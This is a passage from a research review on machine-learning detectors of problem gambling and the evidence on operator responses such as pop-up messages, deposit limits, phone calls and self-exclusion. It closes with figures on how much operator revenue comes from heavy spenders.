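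A French team recruited 9,306 people from all the country's licensed gambling sites through the national regulator. The team's detector had an AUC of 0.83 for scores of 5 or more and 0.88 for scores of 8 or more. Because the records came from every licensed site, this study should miss less gambling than one that uses a single operator's records.

Auer and Griffiths ran a harder test in 2026 on customers of a North American site who had bet in the last 30 days or on the day of the survey. They removed 648 people who played only the lottery, because a model could have scored well just by learning that lottery players rarely have problems. That left 963 people, 168 of them problem gamblers. Logistic regression, the simplest of the five methods, had the highest AUC at 0.789, followed by the random forest at 0.776.

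The errors at the chosen thresholds look much worse. The counts in this table assume a test group of 193 people, including 29 problem gamblers, which is consistent with the published percentages.

| Method | People flagged | Problem gamblers found, out of 29 | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 65 | 15 | 23% | 67% |
| Decision tree | 37 | 9 | 24% | 75% |
| Random forest | 11 | 3 | 27% | 82% |
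| Gradient boosting | 14 | 5 | 36% | 83% |
| Support vector machine | 6 | 1 | 17% | 83% |
| Flagging nobody | 0 | 0 | – | 85% |

Accuracy here is the share of all customers whom the model classifies correctly. Flagging nobody would have been more accurate than using any of the five models, and the method that found the most problem gamblers was the least accurate. This is partly because of the threshold. The random forest ranked people fairly well but gave few of them a high enough score to flag, so a lower threshold would have caught more problem gamblers. The results are also uncertain because there were only 29 cases. If a model finds 15 of them, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 34% to 69%.

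The study also checked calibration, which is whether scores can be read as probabilities. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 people with a score of 0.2 have the problem. None of the five models was well calibrated, and the random forest consistently gave scores that were too low. An operator that used those scores to call everyone with at least a 50% chance of a problem would therefore call fewer people than it intended.

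Auer and Griffiths also conclude that amounts of money add nothing to a model that already includes behavioural markers such as the number of deposits and the length of sessions. The evidence for this is shaky because their full model fitted worse than a smaller model containing only some of the same variables, which cannot happen when both use standard logistic regression on the same people.

*Predicting problem gambling among online sports and race bettors*, a University of Sydney paper by Robert Heirene and others, describes an Australian study of 1,470 customers of two betting sites. The models flagged 65% to 76% of the customers at high risk (sensitivity) and correctly left 71% to 84% of the others unflagged (specificity). Of the customers flagged, 33% to 50% were at high risk (precision). Models using 30 days of records did about as well as models using six months, so an operator would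 not have to wait long to assess a new customer.

The Australian researchers then added survey answers to the account data. Adding the number of betting accounts a person held raised the AUC from 0.752 to 0.758, adding how satisfied they were with their gambling raised it to 0.837, and adding both raised it to 0.850. The satisfaction question improved the model far more than five extra months of betting records did. It is less clear that this would work in practice, because satisfaction with one's gambling is close to what the PGSI covers, such as guilt, and people answered both in the same survey. Customers may also be less candid once they learn that an unhappy answer can lead to restrictions.

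| Where | People | Records used | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain (PwC) | 4,622, middle groups removed | 12 months | 0.905 |
| France | 9,306 | 12 months | 0.83 to 0.88 |
| Quebec | 9,145 | 12 months | 0.83 to 0.84 |
| North America (Auer and Griffiths) | 963, lottery-only players removed | 30 days | 0.789 |
| Australia (University of Sydney) | 1,470 | 30 days | 0.752 |

The studies with longer records have higher AUCs, but the length of the records probably explains little of the difference. The Australian team found almost no benefit from a longer period, and PwC found only small gains after three to six months. The choice of participants seems more important, because a sample with many barely active customers, or without the ambiguous middle groups, is easier for any algorithm to classify.

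### Most models recognise harm that has already happened

In most of the 31 studies, the label and the behaviour covered the same period. A model might use a customer's betting in May to detect whether they had a problem in May. This can help an operator find customers who are already in trouble, but it doesn't predict future problems. Marionneau and colleagues conclude that most models detect only harm that has already occurred.

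By one count, 13 studies had some element of forecasting. Most forecast no further than the next day or so, and the ones that used surveys weren't really forecasts. The Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI) asks about the past 12 months, so a model that uses last year's betting to predict today's answers is estimating how people will describe a period that is already over.

A real forecast would use records from some time before the harm. Hopfgartner and colleagues came closer to this by using the records of 25,720 players to predict self-exclusion in the following month, although self-exclusion has weaknesses as a label. Ghaharian and colleagues propose a more demanding test, using a customer's first seven days to predict a PGSI score of 5 or more six months later. This would require surveying customers repeatedly. It would preferably also exclude those who already had a problem when they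 joined, because a model could otherwise do well just by identifying them.

### New years, new brands and different groups of people

A model's error rates describe the customers and period on which researchers tested it. They can worsen as products, laws and customers change, which is known as drift. For example, a model trained before a cap on deposits may rely on large deposits that are no longer possible. Operators can address drift by continuing to test the model against new labels, but those that get their labels from surveys would need to run a new survey each time.

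Moving a model to another company can cause similar problems. Ghaharian and colleagues cite evidence that payment patterns found at one gambling brand only partly apply to others. They also give the example of a model built in Australia that relies heavily on cancelled withdrawals, which British customers cannot make. Hopfgartner and colleagues, however, studied 1,743 casino players in Britain, Canada and Spain and found that models could identify at-risk players in countries missing from the training data, although local data could improve the results.

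Error rates can also differ by age and sex. A model that includes age will tend to give young gamblers higher scores, because more of them have a problem (10.4% of those aged 18 to 24 in the British survey, against 0.8% of those aged 75 and over). If the same threshold applies to everyone, the model will then detect more of the young problem gamblers, wrongly flag more young people who don't have a problem, and miss more of the older problem gamblers.

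Removing age from the model does not fully solve this, because other markers, such as a preference for certain games, also correlate with age. Even with equal error rates, a flag would be more reliable in some age groups than in others. If sensitivity were 70% and specificity 80% in both groups, 29% of flagged young gamblers would have a problem, compared with fewer than 3% of flagged gamblers over 75. A developer has to decide whether equal error rates or equally reliable flags matter more.

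Few researchers check for such differences. Murch, French and Kairouz (2025), in *Online Gamblers’ Preferences for Performance and Fairness in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, cite work by Percy and colleagues, who combined several models to reduce the differences between men and women on two platforms but could not eliminate them. Auer and Griffiths report that their random forest was 82% accurate for both sexes and similarly accurate at all ages. These figures are weak evidence that the model works equally well for each group, because it found only about one in ten problem gamblers. It could have missed every woman with a problem and still been highly accurate for women overall.

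### Vendors' claims and gamblers' expectations

Companies that sell or run detectors usually advertise a single accuracy figure. Ghaharian and colleagues list claims of over 80% from Sustainable Interaction, 87% from Mindway AI and over 90% from the operator Entain. These figures can't be used to rank the systems, because a program that flags nobody is 90% accurate if 10% of customers have a problem. In the casino example above, flagging nobody would be 84% accurate, compared with 78% for the detector, even though the detector finds 1,120 people in trouble.

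The companies may also have measured different things. One may count a PGSI score of 8 as a problem while another counts self-exclusion, and one may have tested its model on new customers and another on the customers used to train it. Precision also depends on the share of problem gamblers in the test group. A detector with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 80% has a precision of 78% if half of the group are problem gamblers, roughly twice what it would achieve at a real casino. Nobody independent reviews these claims, and companies have little reason to publish poor results. When Marionneau and colleagues looked at 11 commercial and in-house systems, they found too little public information to assess any of them. One vendor let its clients choose which behaviour to count as problematic.

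Murch and colleagues showed 107 Canadian online gamblers charts of 36 hypothetical detectors with different error rates to find out what they would accept. Participants cared about both kinds of error, but when judging how well a detector worked, they gave more weight to missed problem gamblers than to false alarms. They also gave lower ratings to detectors that worked better for one age group than another. The researchers used these answers to derive minimum standards for real-world use: a sensitivity of about 74%, a specificity of about 69%, and equal performance across ages. Most published models fall short on sensitivity or specificity, and hardly any have been tested for fairness. At least one of the Australian models would meet the first two standards, since all of them had a specificity above 70% and the most sensitive reached 76%.

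"Minimum" is too strong a word for these numbers, which are averages over 132 ratings by 22 people for which a statistical model predicted clear approval. Some of the detectors that people approved of must have performed worse. The charts also showed participants how often a detector would be wrong about people with and without problems, but not what share of people had a problem (the base rate). At a lottery where 2% of customers have a problem, a detector that just met these standards would have a precision below 5%, meaning that more than 19 out of 20 flags would be mistaken. If participants had known this, they might have asked for a higher specificity.

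### A proposal for shared tests

Researchers in other areas of machine learning compare models by running them on the same data, but gambling research had no agreed benchmark in 2025. The bwin data came closest, and several teams used them, but most later studies rely on records that operators will not let researchers share. Marionneau and colleagues found that only four of the 31 studies had made their data public.

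Ghaharian and colleagues propose several benchmark datasets, since no single one could cover every use. Some would contain single sessions and others months of play, with separate sets for lotteries, casinos and sports betting. They also want tests limited to highly engaged players. Otherwise, a model might score well just by separating regular gamblers from occasional ones, which is the weakness suspected in the Quebec study. Each dataset would have a stated label, such as a PGSI score of 5 or more, so that everyone using it would predict the same thing.

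Companies could take part without publishing their software. In the simplest arrangement, a company would run its model on the shared records and send its predictions to the organisers, who would compare them with labels they had kept secret. This protects the company's methods, but the organisers could not tell how the company had produced the predictions. Alternatively, the company could submit a sealed copy of the program for the organisers to run on records the company had never seen. This is harder to cheat but takes more work to organise.

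The main obstacle is getting the data. Operators regard customer records as commercially valuable, and the records are sensitive even without names. Artificial records that imitate the statistical patterns of real ones could help with privacy, but they would also reproduce any gaps in the originals. Regulators could require operators to hand over data, which would make it easier to replace old datasets as gambling changes. Spain's regulator has a legal mandate to go further and develop a single detection model that every licensed operator must use. This would remove the need to compare rival systems within the country, but any harm the model failed to detect would be missed at every operator.

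## Messages, limits, breaks and calls: what reduces gambling

An operator that has flagged a customer can respond with anything from an on-screen message to a ban. Customers' gambling rises and falls even without a response, so the most reliable way to test one is to choose at random who gets it and compare them with customers who don't. Few trials have done this with customers a detector had flagged. Most tested a response on new customers, all customers or those who had lost the most, so their results are only a rough guide to how flagged customers would react.

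### Pop-up messages

A pop-up message interrupts play to show gamblers how much time or money they have spent, to correct a mistaken belief about chance, or to ask whether they want to stop. It costs almost nothing to send and can reach everyone who is playing.

In 2021, researchers pooled 18 papers on such messages and estimated an effect of g = 0.505 on gambling behaviour. Hedges' g is the difference between the averages of two groups, divided by the standard deviation. If gamblers in an experiment stake £100 on average without the messages, with a standard deviation of £40, a g of 0.5 means that those who see the messages stake about £20 less.

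The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Do behaviorally informed pop-up messages curb problematic gambling behavior?* (2023) reports two field experiments with much less encouraging results. In the first, an online casino randomly divided its players into four groups for eight weeks in 2020, and the analysis covered 11,064 of them. One group got no messages. The second saw a "reality check" after each hour of continuous play, showing how much they had staked and won or lost. The third saw tips, such as not to gamble to make money. The fourth got a warning at login if they played more than most and their play had recently risen sharply. In the second experiment, 3,089 customers of a betting site got the reality check, the tips, a fortnightly statement of their results, or nothing.

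The table shows each group's turnover, the total amount staked, relative to the group without messages.

| Message | All players | Top quarter by past turnover |
|---|---|---|
| Casino: reality check | +4.5% | −9.7% |
| Casino: tips | +0.3% | −0.8% |
| Casino: high-activity warning | +8.9% | −3.0% |
| Betting: reality check | +2.1% | −3.9% |
| Betting: tips | +5.5% | +8.3% |
| Betting: fortnightly statement | +4.6% | −11.4% |

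Only one of these figures is statistically significant, an 8.9% increase in the amount staked by casino players in the warning group (p = 0.02). The authority nevertheless states in its summary that no message had a significant effect. The increase may be due to chance. If all six messages had no effect, there would be roughly a one in nine chance that at least one would produce a result this extreme among all players.

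The experiments give less certain results for the heaviest players than for the average player. Judging from the published p-values, the reality check is unlikely to have cut casino turnover by more than about 3% overall. Among the top quarter of players, the effect could be anything from a 26% fall to a 6% rise. The authority also removed as outliers the 1% of players with the highest turnover, who may include many of the people who most need help.

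Several differences could explain why the pooled studies report much better results. Fourteen of the 18 papers reported only laboratory experiments, and seven used university students. A student at a simulated slot machine has little reason to keep playing after a message suggests stopping. The pooled analysis found no significant difference between laboratory and real settings, but it included only four estimates from real settings. Only two papers followed people up, for one and two weeks.

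The studies also measured different things. Many of the pooled studies measured behaviour soon after the message, such as the number of spins or whether the session ended. A gambler who stops after a message counts as a success in such a study, even if they start another session an hour later. The Danish experiments measured turnover, which would have included that later session. The choice of measure can affect whether a message appears to work. *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* (Riley, Oakes and Lawn, 2024), a review of 55 studies, describes a laboratory experiment in which messages slowed people's betting during losing streaks but also raised their average stake.

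The pooled analysis also left out messages shown before play began or spread over several weeks. It would therefore have excluded the Danish login warning and the fortnightly statement, so the two sets of results only partly concern the same kind of message.

The Danish players may have ignored the pop-ups, which were easy to dismiss. But a Norwegian trial suggests getting people's attention is not enough. Arshad, Lakew and colleagues (2026), in *Educational interventions for erroneous gambling beliefs among Norwegian online casino players*, studied 18,981 new customers of Norsk Tipping, the state-owned gambling company. The company randomly assigned them on their third day of play to a 49-second video about how casino games work, a three-question quiz on the same facts, or neither. Some could skip the lesson, while others had to finish it before playing or before opening a second game.

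Only 7.1% of Norsk Tipping customers finished the video when it was optional, and 23.6% finished the optional quiz. When customers had to finish before playing, 98% completed the video and 99% the quiz. But customers offered a lesson gambled no less than those who weren't, and were no more likely to take a break, change their loss limit or exclude themselves. Arshad and colleagues did not test whether the lessons changed anyone's beliefs, so the lessons may have taught people nothing, or people may have learned the facts and gambled as before. Norsk Tipping's mandatory spending limits also curb excessive gambling, which leaves less of it for a lesson to reduce.

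### Personalised feedback

Feedback gives people information about their own gambling, such as how much they lost last year, often next to a figure for other gamblers. It could work because many people underestimate their losses. It may also correct a belief that everyone else gambles as much as they do.

*A Meta-analysis of Brief Personalized Feedback Interventions for Problematic Gambling* (2019) pooled 11 studies and found a small benefit of 0.20 standard deviations. Smith, Free and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Feedback Interventions for Indicated Prevention of Gambling Disorder*, reviewed 18 randomised trials with 9,869 participants. At the first follow-up, on average about seven weeks after the feedback, the benefit was only 0.06 standard deviations and could have been due to chance. If monthly spending has a standard deviation of £200, that is a reduction of £12.

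Much of the gap probably arises because the earlier analysis included some trials that combined feedback with workbooks based on cognitive behavioural therapy, while Smith and colleagues left those trials out. Such workbooks can reduce gambling without any feedback.

The benefit does not seem to fade quickly. At the last check in each trial, on average about 30 weeks after the feedback, the effect was 0.10, with a margin of error from 0.02 to 0.18. By then, people who had received feedback were spending less and reporting less harm than the comparison groups, but they gambled about as often. Smith and colleagues suggest that the effect may grow over time, but 15 studies contributed to the early estimate and only 10 to the later one, so the increase may just reflect which trials followed people for longer. Studies of operators' own messages usually follow people for less time. *A Normative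 Feedback Intervention on Gambling Behavior*, a study of at-risk gamblers, cites follow-ups of a few days to three months.

Feedback had a larger early benefit when a therapist delivered it (0.18, compared with 0.03 otherwise). The benefit was also larger when the feedback drew on motivational interviewing (0.19, compared with 0.02 otherwise), in which a counsellor asks questions that lead people to state their own reasons for changing. The trials were not designed to compare these versions directly, and those with therapists may have differed in other ways.

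Operators can send feedback to every customer, but if customers have to sign up for it, the people who most need it may stop using it. Riley and colleagues describe a study of one such tool in which gamblers who screened positive for a gambling problem were more likely than others to switch it off.

### Voluntary limits

A deposit limit lets people commit to a budget before a losing streak affects their judgement. It can work only if they set one, make it low enough to restrict their deposits and leave it in place.

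*Deposit Limit Prompt in Online Gambling for Reducing Gambling Intensity* (Ivanova, Magnusson and Carlbring, 2019) tested whether prompting people to set a deposit limit reduces their losses. Paf, a publicly governed operator based in Finland's Åland Islands, randomly assigned new customers to see a prompt while registering, just before their first deposit, just after it, or not at all. Customers could choose any amount or decline. Lowering a limit took effect at once, but raising or removing it took seven days. The researchers tracked 90 days of gambling by 4,328 customers who mainly played slots. For confidentiality, they rescaled the losses so that the whole sample's median was 100.

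| When the prompt appeared | Share who set a limit | Median net loss (rescaled) |
|---|---|---|
| During registration | 45.0% | 100.0 |
| Before the first deposit | 38.8% | 100.0 |
| After the first deposit | 21.9% | 99.8 |
| No prompt | 6.5% | 99.8 |

Prompting people during registration to set a limit made them about seven times as likely to set one but had no visible effect on losses. Among customers who lost money, the results are compatible with anything from a 20% reduction in losses to a 7% increase. Prompting also had no visible effect among the most active tenth of customers, though that group was too small to rule out a large effect.

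One reason is that many customers had no use for a limit. A quarter never returned after their first day, and the median customer gambled on only three days. Customers who reached their limit could raise it, and about a third of those who set a limit later increased or removed it. Ivanova and colleagues suggest that the customers who most need a limit decline it, remove it or set it too high. Paf funded the lead researcher's doctoral position, but this finding does not favor the company, which could have used a positive result to advertise the prompts as protection.

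Persuading existing customers to set a limit is harder. In Heirene and Gainsbury (2021), *Encouraging and evaluating limit-setting among on-line gamblers*, four Australian betting sites sent messages about deposit limits to randomly chosen customers. Within five days, 161 (0.71%) of the customers who got a message had set a limit, compared with three (0.08%) of those who got no message. The effect did not detectably differ between messages that described the tool, those that mentioned that other people found it helpful and those that stressed the benefit to the customer. Emails worked as well as account notifications.

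This is good evidence that messages lead more people to set limits, but the sites had to message about 160 customers for each additional limit. Even if every new limit halved the customer's gambling, total gambling among the people messaged would fall by only about 0.3%. These customers were also hard to persuade, since most had opted out of setting a limit a few months earlier, when Australian sites required everyone to set one or opt out.

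The Behavioural Insights Team, a British organisation that applies behavioural science to policy, tried to make limits more useful. British sites typically offered a menu of amounts from £5 to thousands, or even hundreds of thousands, of pounds. High options can act as anchors, which pull people's choices towards them. In 2020, the team invited 45,000 bet365 customers to set a limit and randomly showed each one the usual menu, a menu with lower amounts, or an empty box to type a figure in.

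Customers chose limits that were 45% lower with the shorter menu and 46% lower with the empty box than with the usual menu. Average deposits over the next 30 days were £446 with the usual menu, £426 with the shorter menu and £361 with the box, but these differences could be due to chance. The comparison covers only the 1,731 people who set a limit, 4% of those invited.

### Why it misleads to compare people who choose a tool with people who don't

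Heirene and Gainsbury also report that customers who set limits later reduced their average bets and net losses more than customers who did not. The limits may not have caused this difference, because the researchers randomly chose who got a message, but customers decided for themselves whether to set a limit.

People often set a limit after losing more than usual. Suppose a woman normally loses £200 a month, then loses £500 in March and sets a monthly limit of £400. In April she loses £200, as usual. Her losses have fallen by 60% since she set the limit, even though it never blocked a deposit. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Other people set a limit because they have already decided to cut back, and would have done so without the tool.

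The Paf trial shows that the bias can go in either direction. Among customers who saw no prompt, those who set a limit and kept it lost nearly three times as much as those who set none, presumably because heavy gamblers were more likely to look for the tool. Among customers prompted during registration, those who set a limit and kept it lost about a third less than those who set none. Taken alone, the first result might lead an analyst to conclude that limits are harmful, and the second to recommend them to everyone. The randomized comparison showed no effect of the prompts on losses.

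The size of a limit can mislead in the same way. *Loss Limits as a Predictor of Future Gambling Behavior*, a study of 104,413 customers of the Norwegian horse-racing operator Norsk Rikstoto, found that people with higher loss limits in 2021 generally spent more in 2023. Customers in the lowest band, up to 5,000 kroner, spent 7,885 kroner on average, against 12,320 for those without a personal limit. Low limits may have restrained some of them, but people who intend to spend little also have no reason to choose a high limit. The choice of a limit can therefore help a detector even if limits do nothing to reduce gambling.

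### Mandatory breaks

A mandatory break stops play for a fixed time, whether or not the gambler wants to stop. It is meant to interrupt a run of quick decisions and give the gambler time to reconsider. ChatGPT's break reminders differ because they are only messages.

Riley and colleagues describe two studies in real gambling settings. In Norway, a 90-second break after an hour of play did not reduce gambling among 7,190 users of video lottery terminals, which resemble slot machines. Auer and Griffiths studied 2,021 British customers of a European online operator that automatically started a 60-minute break once a customer had made ten deposits in 24 hours. On the day of a break, the share who stopped depositing rose from 27% to 68%, and the share who stopped gambling rose from 0.1% to 45%.

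The longer break looks far more effective, but the two studies differ in more than the length of the break. The hour-long break applied only to people who had just made ten deposits, some of whom may have been about to run out of money. The operator imposed it on all of them, so there was no randomly chosen comparison group that could keep gambling. People could also have spent the hour gambling on another site, or gambled more the next day.

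Short breaks may even have drawbacks. In one laboratory experiment with 74 regular gamblers, a three-minute pause made people bet more slowly while they were losing. But in another, with 141 students, cravings to gamble rose after a break, and rose more after eight minutes than after three. A break might need to last until the urge passes, but nobody has tested a range of lengths on a real gambling site.

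Operators can also slow down the game. Riley and colleagues report an experiment in which 1,002 experienced online gamblers played roulette at either normal or reduced speed. Those who played the slower game bet less money in total but played for longer. A company that measured only time would have concluded that the slower game made things worse.

### Mandatory loss limits

One of the two rules that countries call a "mandatory limit" requires customers to set a limit before they can gamble but lets them choose any amount. Italy has such a rule for deposits, according to Heirene and Gainsbury. A required limit does little if it is too high to affect anyone. At Norsk Rikstoto, the median new loss limit in 2021 was 10,000 kroner, but the highest was 1.5 million.

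The other rule sets a limit that customers cannot raise. In 2019, Finland's national operator Veikkaus capped losses on fast games at €1,000 a day and €2,000 a month, as Ivanova and colleagues note. Unlike a message, the limit doesn't depend on the gambler's attention, willpower or wish to stop. But it also applies to wealthy customers who can afford larger losses, and losing €2,000 a month would still ruin many people.

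The trials described here do not show how much a fixed ceiling reduces gambling or harm overall. Ivanova and colleagues point out that measuring this would require randomly assigning people to mandatory limits of a given size. Such a trial would show whether people below the ceiling treat it as a target, and whether people who hit it stop for the month or open an account elsewhere.

### Telephone calls to heavy spenders

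The best evidence for contacting gamblers directly comes from a trial at Norsk Tipping, described in *Reaching Out to Big Losers* (Jonsson, Hodgins and colleagues, 2020). The researchers took customers from the 0.5% who had lost most in the previous year and formed 1,003 groups of three people of the same sex and similar age and losses. In each group, they randomly assigned one person to get a phone call, one to get a letter and one to hear nothing. The average participant was 53 and had lost about 88,000 kroner in 2016, or roughly $10,000 at the time.

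The callers had training in motivational interviewing. They told customers that they were among those who had lost the most, asked them to estimate their losses for the year and offered to tell them the actual figure. They then encouraged customers to think about their gambling and helped those who wanted to set a limit or take a break. The average call lasted six minutes. The letter covered the same points as far as the format allowed.

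Over the next 12 months, theoretical losses fell by 30% in the phone group, 13% in the letter group and 7% in the group without contact, according to *Reaching out to big losers leads to sustained reductions in gambling*, the follow-up to the trial. The comparison with the last group is necessary because the researchers had chosen people after a year of heavy losses, and some of them would have lost less the next year anyway.

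Those percentages come from the 596 groups in which the call and the letter both reached the right person. Staff spoke to only 633 of the 1,003 people assigned to a call. People who answer and agree to talk may be more willing to change than those who don't, so the 30% probably overstates what a calling programme would achieve across everyone on its list. If the people staff didn't reach behaved like the group without contact, the average fall across the whole phone group would be about 21%. In the follow-up, the phone group still did better than the group without contact when the analysis included everyone assigned to a call. A real benefit therefore seems likely, though its size is less certain than the 30% suggests.

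People who mainly played casino games reduced their gambling more after a call than after a letter, but for people who mainly played lotteries, a call worked no better than a letter. At the end of the call, staff rated 58% of the casino players as motivated to change, compared with 26% of the lottery players. An operator with few trained callers could reasonably phone the casino players first and write to the lottery players.

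Norsk Tipping is state-owned and has few legal competitors in Norway, so a private company might get different results. *Motivational telephone intervention to risk gamblers by a state-owned gambling operator*, a Swedish study, says the Norwegian findings need to be repeated in other settings.

Later studies more closely match how a detection system works, but their comparisons are weaker. Kira Landauer summarises research by Jonsson and others on 4,752 Norsk Tipping customers whom the company selected for calls from 2022 to 2024. Some had high losses, some had a high-risk rating from a tracking system, and others had contacted the company themselves. Of these customers, 57% completed a call. Over the next 12 weeks, they gambled on fewer days and lost less than in the 12 weeks before.

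This study had no comparison group of similar customers who were not called, so it cannot separate the effect of the calls from regression to the mean. Some of the largest falls in gambling were among new customers with high losses and people whose risk rating had just risen. These groups' gambling is also the most likely to drop by itself after a sudden peak. Customers with a long-standing high-risk rating changed least. About 44% of customers lowered their loss limit during the call, and they then cut their gambling more than the others did. But they chose to lower it, so they may already have been more determined to cut down.

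In the Netherlands, an operator contacted customers whom tracking software had flagged. Researchers compared them with matched customers who were not contacted. Over the next 30 days, the contacted customers deposited and staked less money and spent less time gambling, though they gambled on about as many days. The 700 people who got a phone call did not cut back significantly more than the 1,876 who got an email. Calls cost much more than emails, so this result casts some doubt on whether they are worth the money. But the operator may have phoned the more serious cases, which would make calls look less effective than they are.

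### Self-exclusion

Self-exclusion should stop gambling completely at the company or venues it covers. It reaches people who have already decided they need a barrier and lets them lock themselves out while their resolve is strong. Some schemes also let relatives or operators exclude a person. Switzerland requires its casinos to exclude people they believe are gambling beyond their means, and the ban applies at every casino in the country.

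Several studies in the review by Riley and colleagues found that people had fewer gambling problems or gambled less after excluding themselves. In one, problem gambling symptoms had fallen after six months, but fell less among the fifth of participants who had tried to break their exclusion. In another, about a third of people in a scheme that covered several venues went back to one of them to gamble. These studies have the same weakness as studies of voluntary limits, because most people exclude themselves at a low point, when their situation is more likely to improve than worsen.

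A randomised trial avoided this problem but tested only a seven-day exclusion from gambling websites. The exclusion reduced cravings and mistaken beliefs about gambling but did not change how much people gambled in the short term. Longer exclusions may do more. Twelve months after their self-exclusion ended, online poker players spent less time and money overall than similar players who had never excluded themselves. But heavy gamblers who had chosen exclusions of less than three months spent as much as the comparison group. Again, people who choose a long exclusion may be more determined to stop.

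More than two-thirds of the poker players in a related study returned to gambling after their first exclusion. Riley and colleagues conclude that exclusion schemes need better support when people join and when they leave. An online tutorial for people about to return made no difference in one study, but people who gambled again after their exclusion kept their earlier improvements 6 and 12 months later.

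### Gambling that moves to another operator

Most of these studies have records from only one company. If a customer's monthly losses with that company fall from £1,000 to £700 after a phone call, but they start losing £200 a month on a new site, the company would record a £300 reduction when the total fell by only £100. Random assignment doesn't fix this, because the intervention may lead people to gamble elsewhere while the comparison group stays with the company.

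Researchers call this displacement, and they have reason to take it seriously. Most of the problem gamblers in PwC's survey used more than one site, so they could switch to another account they already had. Even Norsk Tipping received only about 67% of Norway's gambling revenue, counting unregulated companies, in the period Arshad and colleagues studied. In Switzerland, many people whom casinos had excluded kept gambling at casinos across the border.

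Researchers know little about how much gambling people move to other companies after a message, limit or call. Håkansson, Franklin and colleagues (2022), in *Responsible gambling through a motivational telephone intervention to high-risk gamblers*, surveyed 197 customers whom Sweden's state operator had phoned, partly because researchers had rarely studied whether such calls drive people to other companies. In the Norwegian trial, more than 93% of participants were still Norsk Tipping customers a year later, so few had left altogether, but those who stayed could have moved part of their gambling. A regulator with data from every licensed site, like the French records used to train a detector, could check this at least for legal gambling.

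Measures that block gambling outright carry the greatest risk of displacement, because a customer who reaches a fixed loss limit can only continue somewhere else. A customer can ignore a pop-up and keep gambling in the same place. If each company sets a limit of €500 a month, a person with accounts at four companies can still lose €2,000 a month.

Banks can cover more of a person's gambling than a single gambling company can, because they see payments to many companies. They offer spending limits and blocks on gambling transactions, but many customers don't know about these tools, according to the Behavioural Insights Team's *Financial institutions as harm reducers* (2026). The team tested messages in Danske Bank's app that encouraged people to use the tools. A person with several bank accounts might still need a block on each.

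### Ranking the responses

This ranking reflects how strong the evidence is that each response reduces gambling. It gives most weight to random assignment, real customers and long follow-up.

| Rank | Response | Main evidence | Who is reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Phone calls to heavy spenders | One randomised trial with a year of account records; losses fell 30% after a completed call and 7% without contact | 63% of those assigned to a call |
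| 2 | Personalised feedback | 18 randomised trials; a small average benefit, larger with a therapist | Potentially every customer |
| 3 | Self-exclusion | Follow-up studies show less gambling, but usually without random assignment; breaches are common | People who volunteer |
| 4 | Mandatory breaks of an hour | One study without random assignment; 45% stopped gambling on the day of the break | People who trigger the break |
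| 5 | Fixed loss limits | No randomised trial among these studies; they cap losses at one operator | Everyone who would exceed the limit |
| 6 | Prompts to set a voluntary limit | Randomised trials show more limits but no fall in losses | From under 1% of existing customers to 45% of new ones |
| 7 | General pop-up messages | Short-term effects, mostly in laboratories; no fall in turnover in two field experiments | Everyone playing |

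The bottom two rank low because researchers have tested them on real customers and found no reduction in gambling. Long breaks and fixed loss limits rank in the middle because the evidence is thin, and a proper trial by an operator or regulator could move them up or down.

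## How operators' revenue affects when they act

The customers an operator has most reason to call are often those who bring in the most money. Acting on signs of harm therefore tends to reduce the operator's revenue, and in most countries the operator also decides how strong those signs must be before it acts.

### How much revenue the heaviest gamblers provide

The most detailed British figures come from *The Dependence of Online Gambling Businesses on High-Spending Customers* (Forrest and McHale, 2024), which analysed 139,152 accounts at seven large operators over the year to June 2019, weighted to represent 10.2 million accounts. These operators took 85.5% of the revenue from online betting in Great Britain and 37.5% of the revenue from online slots, casino games and bingo.

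The table ranks customers by how much they staked. The last column combines the published revenue shares with the average loss per account, which was about £275 for the year.

| Customers, ranked by amount staked | Share of revenue | Average loss in the year |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 37.4% | £10,300 |
| Next 4% | 29.5% | £2,000 |
| Next 15% | 22.3% | £410 |
| Next 30% | 10.3% | £94 |
| Bottom 50% | 0.5% | £3 |

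An operator could lose half of its customers with little effect on its revenue, but losing the top 1% would cut that revenue by more than a third. Other industries also depend on their highest-spending customers, though usually less. Forrest and McHale cite a study of 339 American companies in which the top fifth of customers provided 67% of sales on average. In the gambling data, the top fifth provided 89% of revenue.

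Forrest and McHale ranked people by stakes because ranking them by losses lets winners distort the revenue shares. Suppose four customers lose £100, £20, £10 and £10, and a fifth wins £40. The operator keeps £100 overall, so the biggest loser accounts for 100% of its revenue and the two biggest losers for 120%. This matters in political debates because people often quote revenue shares without saying how they ranked the customers.

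### How much comes from people with gambling problems

*Gambling Harm—Time for Action* (2026), the House of Lords Liaison Committee's follow-up to a 2020 inquiry, concluded that the industry relies particularly on a small proportion of higher-spending customers and makes disproportionate profits from people in deprived areas. For online slots, casino games and bingo, NatCen, a British research institute, found that the most deprived fifth of areas supplied 29.2% of the players and 25.2% of the revenue. People there were more likely to play, but the average player lost somewhat less than players elsewhere.

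In June 2026, the campaigner Will Prochaska told the House of Lords Liaison Committee that 60% of the gambling industry's profits had come from 5% of customers, and that later evidence put the online figure at 86% (transcript, *Social and economic impact of the gambling industry*, 2026). Two hours later, a committee member told ministers that 86% of profits relied on people experiencing gambling harm.

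Neither figure supports that last claim. *Supplementary Written Evidence from Dan Waugh, Partner at Regulus Partners (GAM0012)* traces both to their origins. Waugh is an industry analyst who used to work for the gambling company Rank, but his objections can be checked against the numbers. The 60% began as an estimate of the share of online stakes placed by people who scored 1 or more on the PGSI, who were about a quarter of online gamblers. The think tank ResPublica instead paired the 60% with their share of the whole population, including people who never gamble, which was about 5%. The estimate also used stakes, which are a poor guide to profit.

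The 86% figure covers online betting only. It is the share of revenue that came from the top 5% of betting accounts, whether or not their holders had a gambling problem. The accounts were probably ranked by losses, since when Forrest and McHale rank betting customers by stakes, the top 5% account for 67%.

Surveys can estimate how much revenue comes from problem gamblers, which account records alone cannot show because they contain no diagnosis, but survey figures for spending are less reliable. The review *Gambling consumption and harm* describes a Finnish survey in which people with a gambling problem made up 2.8% of the group studied and accounted for 18.8% of spending. The top 4.2% of spenders accounted for half of all spending. Of these top spenders, 29% had a gambling problem, and they made up 46% of all the people in the group studied who had one.

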